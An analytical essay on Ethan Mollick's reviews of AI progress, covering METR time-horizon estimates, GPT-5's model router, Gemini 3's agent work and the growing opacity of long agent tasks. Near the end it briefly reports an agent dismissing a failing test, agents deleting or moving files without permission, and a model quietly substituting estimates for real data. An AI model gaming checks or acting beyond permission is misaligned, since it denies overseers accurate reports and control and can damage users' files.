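By October 2026 Mollick had a better basis for talking about doubling. Using METR's data, he wrote that the amount of human work an AI could do had doubled eight times, from four minutes to 17 hours in April 2026. The figures are consistent, since four minutes doubled eight times is 1,024 minutes, or just over 17 hours. This time horizon is measured in hours of skilled human work, whereas "capabilities" in 2024 had no unit.

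The starting date is less clear. Mollick counted the doublings from GPT-4's release in March 2023, which gives a doubling time of 4.6 months, but he also dated the four-minute task to 2024, which would give a doubling time closer to three months. METR (2026) revised its estimates in January 2026 and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. The revision also cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, so the four-minute figure also depends on which set of tasks METR used.

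Estimates at the top of the curve are even less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was this wide because too few of METR's tasks were long enough to challenge the model. Mollick made a similar point when he wrote that the benchmark "ran out". He added that other studies suggested 17 weeks of work or more. At 40 hours a week, that is 680 hours, or 40 times the 17 hours he cited from METR.

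A month later METR updated its benchmark. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new version added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure, which is a reason to treat a figure as large as 17 weeks with caution.

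METR's estimate of how fast time horizons double is more reliable than its estimate of any single model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

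Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Three of Mollick's eight doublings, from four minutes to 32, fall almost entirely within that range, so they probably represent much less progress than the five that followed.

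### What a time horizon leaves out

Mollick told readers in *The twilight of the chatbots* (June 2026) that they could get "sixteen hours or more of work from a single prompt". This leaves out the condition that the model fails half the time. One of the measure's creators at METR (2026) had warned against this reading in a January 2026 note on its limits. Some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and METR would need far larger and better benchmarks to estimate a horizon at 99%. A 17-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model works unattended for 17 hours, since models usually finish much faster than people.

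The horizon also depends on the kind of task measured. According to the note, horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. METR's tasks are self-contained, with none of the back-and-forth with other people that fills most long projects. Most have answers that a computer can check, though the November 2026 update included some that don't. Newsroom America reports that models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Mollick found the same weakness in judgment in Fable, and these results don't depend on examples chosen for a newsletter.

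AI also looks less capable in data on work inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data that OpenAI and Google had released on their staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolation is the weak point, because Naam inferred those horizons from Epoch's index and METR didn't measure them directly. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible, which he discusses in an addendum. But the error would have to be very large to account for the whole gap.

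"Steady" may also be the wrong word because progress appears to have sped up since. METR examined Anthropic's internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, which includes nearly all of Mollick's reviews from Claude 3 onward. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

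## GPT-5 and Gemini 3: from answering questions to doing work

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and Mollick, who had early access, reviewed it in One Useful Thing the same day. He called it "a big deal", more because it "just does stuff" than because of its intelligence. GPT-5 picked the model and the amount of thinking for each request, and often did more than the user asked.

Mollick thought this would solve two problems he often saw when talking to people about AI. Many ChatGPT users had stayed with GPT-4o, because OpenAI made its fast, weaker models the default and it was hard to tell from the names which other models were better. Many people also didn't know what an AI could do for them or what to ask it for.

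### Fourteen sentences

To demonstrate, Mollick pasted the opening paragraph of his review into ChatGPT and told GPT-5 to do something "very dramatic" that would fit into the next paragraph. It thought for 24 seconds and wrote 14 sentences, beginning "Thunderstruck. Here, watch. I build worlds." Each sentence is one word longer than the one before, and the sentences' first letters spell "This is a big deal". Most words in a sentence also start with the same letter. The eighth sentence reads "Behold: business plans, blueprints, briefs, beautifully built, briskly."

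Mollick had asked for none of these tricks. They are hard to combine because the hidden phrase determines how each sentence starts and the sentence's position determines its length, so changing one word to improve the alliteration can break the count. The count is correct throughout if "long-term" is one word. Mollick pointed out that eight months earlier, AI couldn't count the Rs in "strawberry". He also praised the style, which seems generous, since most of the meaning is lost to alliteration by the tenth sentence, where "goals get generated, guarded, and guaranteed gracefully".

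### A startup and a city

Mollick then turned to GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning model in the GPT-5 family. In one prompt, he asked for ten startup ideas suited to a former entrepreneurship professor, told the model to pick the best and figure out what he needed to do to win, and ended with "do it". The model produced a business idea with draft landing pages, LinkedIn copy and simple financials. It also suggested further steps and carried them out, producing spreadsheets, research plans and websites. Mollick judged the package a high-quality start that would have taken a team of MBAs a couple of hours.

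Mollick also asked GPT-5 for a "procedural brutalist building creator" with buildings he could drag and edit, adding "think hard" to the prompt. A couple of minutes later he had a working 3D city builder. He kept typing versions of "make it better", and GPT-5 added neon lights, traffic, facade editing and a way to save the city. He never looked at the code. When an error appeared, he pasted it in and GPT-5 fixed it. With earlier models he had often ended up in a "doom loop", where each fix created new errors.

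Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, answered the review point by point. He accepted Mollick's estimate of the startup package's quality but asked why anyone should think Mollick wanted it. A proactive assistant is useful only if it has a good sense of what its employer wants. The objection is fair, since Mollick never said he would use the documents. Mowshowitz also doubted that the city builder did anything new, and called the recovery from errors great but "a very different type of improvement". But it may be the improvement that matters most to someone who can't read code and so can't rescue a project stuck in a doom loop. A single project can't show how reliably GPT-5 avoids such loops.

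### Two thirds of the otters

Mollick found a weakness in how GPT-5 chose a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a router that sends each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoner. The router considers the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, the tools it needs and explicit wording such as "think hard about this". Once users reach their usage limits, smaller versions of both models handle their requests. OpenAI lists the reasoner as the successor to o3 and the fast model as the successor to GPT-4o. Requests that the router judged easy therefore went to the successor of the model Mollick wanted people to stop relying on.

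Mollick tested the router by asking for his usual otter, this time using a laptop on a plane, as an SVG file, so the model had to draw it in code without seeing the result. About two thirds of the time, GPT-5 treated this as an easy problem and answered instantly, presumably with its weakest model. Otherwise it thought for 6 or 7 seconds and drew a much better otter. When he chose GPT-5 Thinking and encouraged it to think hard, it took at least 30 seconds and added a steaming coffee cup and clouds moving past the window. He couldn't tell how the router decided, but he found that including "think hard" improved his chances of getting a better drawing.

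Two days after the launch, Mollick wrote more bluntly that people who didn't pay for model switching, or didn't know which model to pick, would "sometimes get the best available AI & sometimes get one of the worst" (quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog, 2025). The model could even change within a conversation. He pointed to rankings by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, where GPT-5 ranked first at its high reasoning setting but below the older GPT-4.1 at its minimal one.

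### Which GPT-5 most people used

Mollick based his praise almost entirely on the reasoning model. He named GPT-5 Thinking in the startup test, added "think hard" to the city prompt, and watched the model think for 24 seconds before it wrote the acrostic. Only the otter test in the review showed how the default handled an ordinary request, and it usually did badly. He hinted at this gap when he wrote that "at least the large GPT-5 Thinking model is excellent" and that he trusted the less powerful versions much less.

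Three weeks later, in *Mass Intelligence* on One Useful Thing, he called the debut messy and confusing and said the router "did not work well at first". But he also cited OpenAI figures that showed early success. Within a few days of launch, the share of users who had used a reasoning model rose from 7% to 24% among paying customers and from almost zero to 7% among free users.

Mowshowitz put free users at 98% of the total, so about 7% of all users had tried a reasoner. ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users, so that was roughly 50 million people. The router did take better models to a large new audience, but most users still hadn't tried the kind of model that Mollick was praising.

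Public reaction to GPT-5 was mixed at best. *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) described customers mourning older models they had used as therapists, friends and romantic partners, and developers complaining of worse performance. Gary Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". OpenAI quickly brought GPT-4o back for paying users.

Tyler Cowen, who also had early access to GPT-5, wrote in Marginal Revolution's *GPT-5, a short and enthusiastic review* that it was much better than o3 on his own topics, including Irish coinage disputes of 1724 and the cuisine of northern Ghana. He praised its "uncanny sense of what you might want to ask next", which is close to what Mollick liked about it.

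Mowshowitz was more critical, calling GPT-5 a good but not great set of models with a botched launch. He thought the Thinking and Pro versions were substantial upgrades, and that many complaints could have come from people using the wrong version. But he didn't think the router had solved the problem of choosing a model. It chose erratically, couldn't send requests to ChatGPT's own Agent Mode or Deep Research, and couldn't help users decide when to use Claude or Gemini instead. Users who chose GPT-5 Thinking by hand now had to wait even on easy questions, because OpenAI relied on the router to send those elsewhere.

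According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast and Thinking modes*, some users suspected that the router was sending expensive requests to cheaper models, and OpenAI soon restored manual control. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* similarly argued that people had no real incentive to trust a company to choose a model for them.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that on December 11, 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan. Their default became GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series. Mollick had expected automatic selection to help these users most, and they had it for four months. By late 2026, OpenAI was instead advertising that users could choose how much GPT-6 thinks.

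### Gemini 3 and the candy-powered starship

The models' tendency to act beyond the request lasted longer, and Mollick made it the theme of his review of Google's Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils More Advanced Model as Race With Google Heats Up* (2025) said the launch was well received and had put OpenAI on the defensive. In One Useful Thing's *Three Years from GPT-3 to Gemini 3*, Mollick noted that the model led on most benchmarks, though perhaps not against the $200 GPT-5 Pro, and then moved on from benchmarks.

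Mollick gave Gemini 3 a screenshot of a post from November 2022, when he had been impressed that an AI could write about a candy-powered starship escaping otters. He asked it to show how far AI had come since then "by doing stuff". Gemini built a small playable game in which he used the power of candy to escape the otters, with short poems and running updates. He admitted that regular readers probably knew AI could do this.

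He found Antigravity more interesting. Google launched this harness alongside Gemini 3. Like Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, it lets an agent write and run programs on the user's computer. Mollick argued that people who don't program should care about such tools, because nearly everything on a computer is ultimately code. An agent that can write code can also read files, build websites and make presentations. The user gives instructions in English, and the agent reports to an inbox when it needs permission or help.

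### Checking his own predictions

Mollick gave Antigravity a folder of all his newsletter posts and asked it to build an attractive site listing his predictions about AI and to search the web to see which had come true. The agent read the files and gave him a plan to edit or approve. He made a couple of small changes. It then did the research, built the site and took over his browser to confirm that the site worked. He reviewed the results and suggested improvements, as he would have with a person.

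Mollick spotted no hallucinations, but he corrected some judgment calls and some misunderstandings of what he wanted. These corrections weaken the test, because deciding whether a loosely worded prediction came true is a judgment call, and the predictions were his own.

His review quotes a prediction he made just after ChatGPT's release, that AI would change the world much sooner than expected and would first disrupt analytic, creative and writing jobs. "I think I got that one right," he wrote. The review doesn't tally his correct and incorrect predictions. In March 2024, he wrongly expected models like GPT-5 within months.

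### A 14-page paper

In the hardest test, Mollick gave Gemini 3 decade-old files from his crowdfunding research, with outdated statistical formats and names like "project_final_seriously_this_time_done.xls". The model worked out the files' structure, recovered corrupted data and prepared it for a new analysis. Mollick then asked for an original, journal-style paper on an important theoretical topic in entrepreneurship or business strategy, leaving the model to choose the topic and hypothesis. After a couple of vague commands such as "build it out more, make it better", the model had produced a 14-page paper.

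Gemini had devised its own measure of how unusual a crowdfunding idea was, by converting project descriptions into a form it could compare mathematically. It wrote the code, ran it and checked the results. The choice of question impressed Mollick most, because finding an interesting topic that the available data can answer is one of the hardest things to teach.

Mollick compared the paper to the work of a competent graduate student, partly because he had set an assignment typical of the second year of a PhD. It also had faults he knew from students' work. Some statistical methods needed more work, some approaches weren't the best available, and some theorizing went beyond the evidence. The paper "improved tremendously" when he gave the kind of loose suggestions he would give a student, such as covering more of the crowdfunding research to establish the methodology.

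This is better evidence than the game or the website because the paper was in Mollick's own field. But the comparison covers only one assignment, and a PhD student also has to defend the work and keep a project going for years.

### Three years of change

Mollick concluded from the three years since ChatGPT's release that AI development hadn't slowed significantly, that errors had become subtler and more human, and that the person's role was moving from "human who fixes AI mistakes" to "human who directs AI work". He wrote that "less than 1,000 days" separated the otter poem from his debate with an agent over statistical methods. His review came 1,084 days after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, but the discrepancy doesn't affect his argument.

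One good model isn't enough to show that progress hasn't slowed, and three months before Gemini 3, some people had concluded from GPT-5 that it had. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, told Goldman that each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 had been a massive jump, while the step to GPT-5 was "not noticeably better". But when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, users had already had o3 for nearly four months, so much of the improvement since GPT-4 was familiar.

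Mollick was right that there had been no marked slowdown, even though GPT-5 could feel like a small step. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* called the model "uneventful" but included METR's time-horizon chart, updated with GPT-5, which showed horizons still doubling about every seven months. That trend supports Mollick's claim much better than his starship game does.

### Competence and opacity

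Subtler errors are also harder to catch. Mollick had written about this in *On Working with Wizards*, published in One Useful Thing two months before Gemini 3. He had asked GPT-5 Pro to critique the methods of his job market paper, his first major academic work, and to apply better ones. The paper had taken him over a year and had passed peer review at a major journal. In less than ten minutes, GPT-5 Pro produced a detailed critique, with a description of new simulations and the conclusion that the paper's main claim held up. It also identified a small mismatch between two tables that nobody had noticed.

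Mollick checked the mismatch and found it was real. He couldn't tell how the model had found it, or whether it had done everything else it described. Comparing two tables takes minutes, but confirming that the main claim held up would have meant redoing the analysis, so he had to take that more important finding largely on trust.

He concluded that "competence and opacity rise together". A flawed AI analysis may give no sign that anything is wrong, unlike a faulty GPS, which soon leads a driver to a dead end. He advised users to learn which tasks to hand over entirely and to become good judges of finished work. Because perfect verification was becoming impossible, he also suggested asking whether a result is useful enough for its purpose. That standard suits a first draft of a pitch deck much better than a medical or financial decision.

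In September, Mollick saw people becoming the audience for AI's work, and by November he saw them as its managers. The difference lay partly in the software. Antigravity showed him a plan and checked in with him, which he said made him feel in control, whereas GPT-5 Pro revealed very little of what it had done. A reader of the September essay had argued that opacity is largely a design choice. Because Claude Code displays its steps, this reader had often caught it dismissing a failing test and stepped in.

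Control also depends on what an agent does without asking. Mollick warned at the end of his Gemini 3 review that agents with access to a computer can move or delete files without permission and can expose private documents. He suspected that developers would fix many of these problems as they adapted the tools for people who don't code. The warning qualifies his picture of a human directing the work, since an agent can delete a file before its manager has a chance to approve or refuse.

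### Hours of unsupervised work

By June 2026, showing every step no longer solved the problem. Mollick asked Claude Fable for an isochrone map, which shows how far a traveler can get from a city in a given time. No earlier model had made one that was even halfway usable. Fable worked for several hours. It sent other AI agents to research travel times, collected rail schedules, road speeds and data on over 2,200 flights, and tested its own code. Mollick noticed that the times for remote places such as Greenland were only estimates, so he told it to find the real ones. Groups of agents then checked one another's research and worked out how often ships sail to Pitcairn Island.

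Mollick called his own role "extremely limited". Fable had made hundreds of small decisions that he hadn't seen, and the full record would have been too long to be worth following. The result was "the ultimate black box". The Greenland estimates also suggest that fixing mistakes was still part of the job. He found that shortcut by looking at the finished map, and he could easily have missed similar ones in less conspicuous places.

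Later that month, he wrote in One Useful Thing that people should think of themselves as managers of agents. He cited a study by OpenAI and academic economists in which a quarter of OpenAI's workers ran at least four agents at once every week. He also described a study of Claude Code users in which software engineers succeeded at coding tasks about as often as people in other professions. Success depended on how well users knew the field they were working in.

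That finding supports his view that experts should direct the work, but it is in tension with a concern he had raised in the wizards essay, that people lose a chance to build the judgment needed to check an AI's work each time they hand it a task. Mollick could see that Gemini's theorizing went beyond its evidence because he had spent years doing such research himself. A student who learns mainly by directing agents may find such problems much harder to spot.
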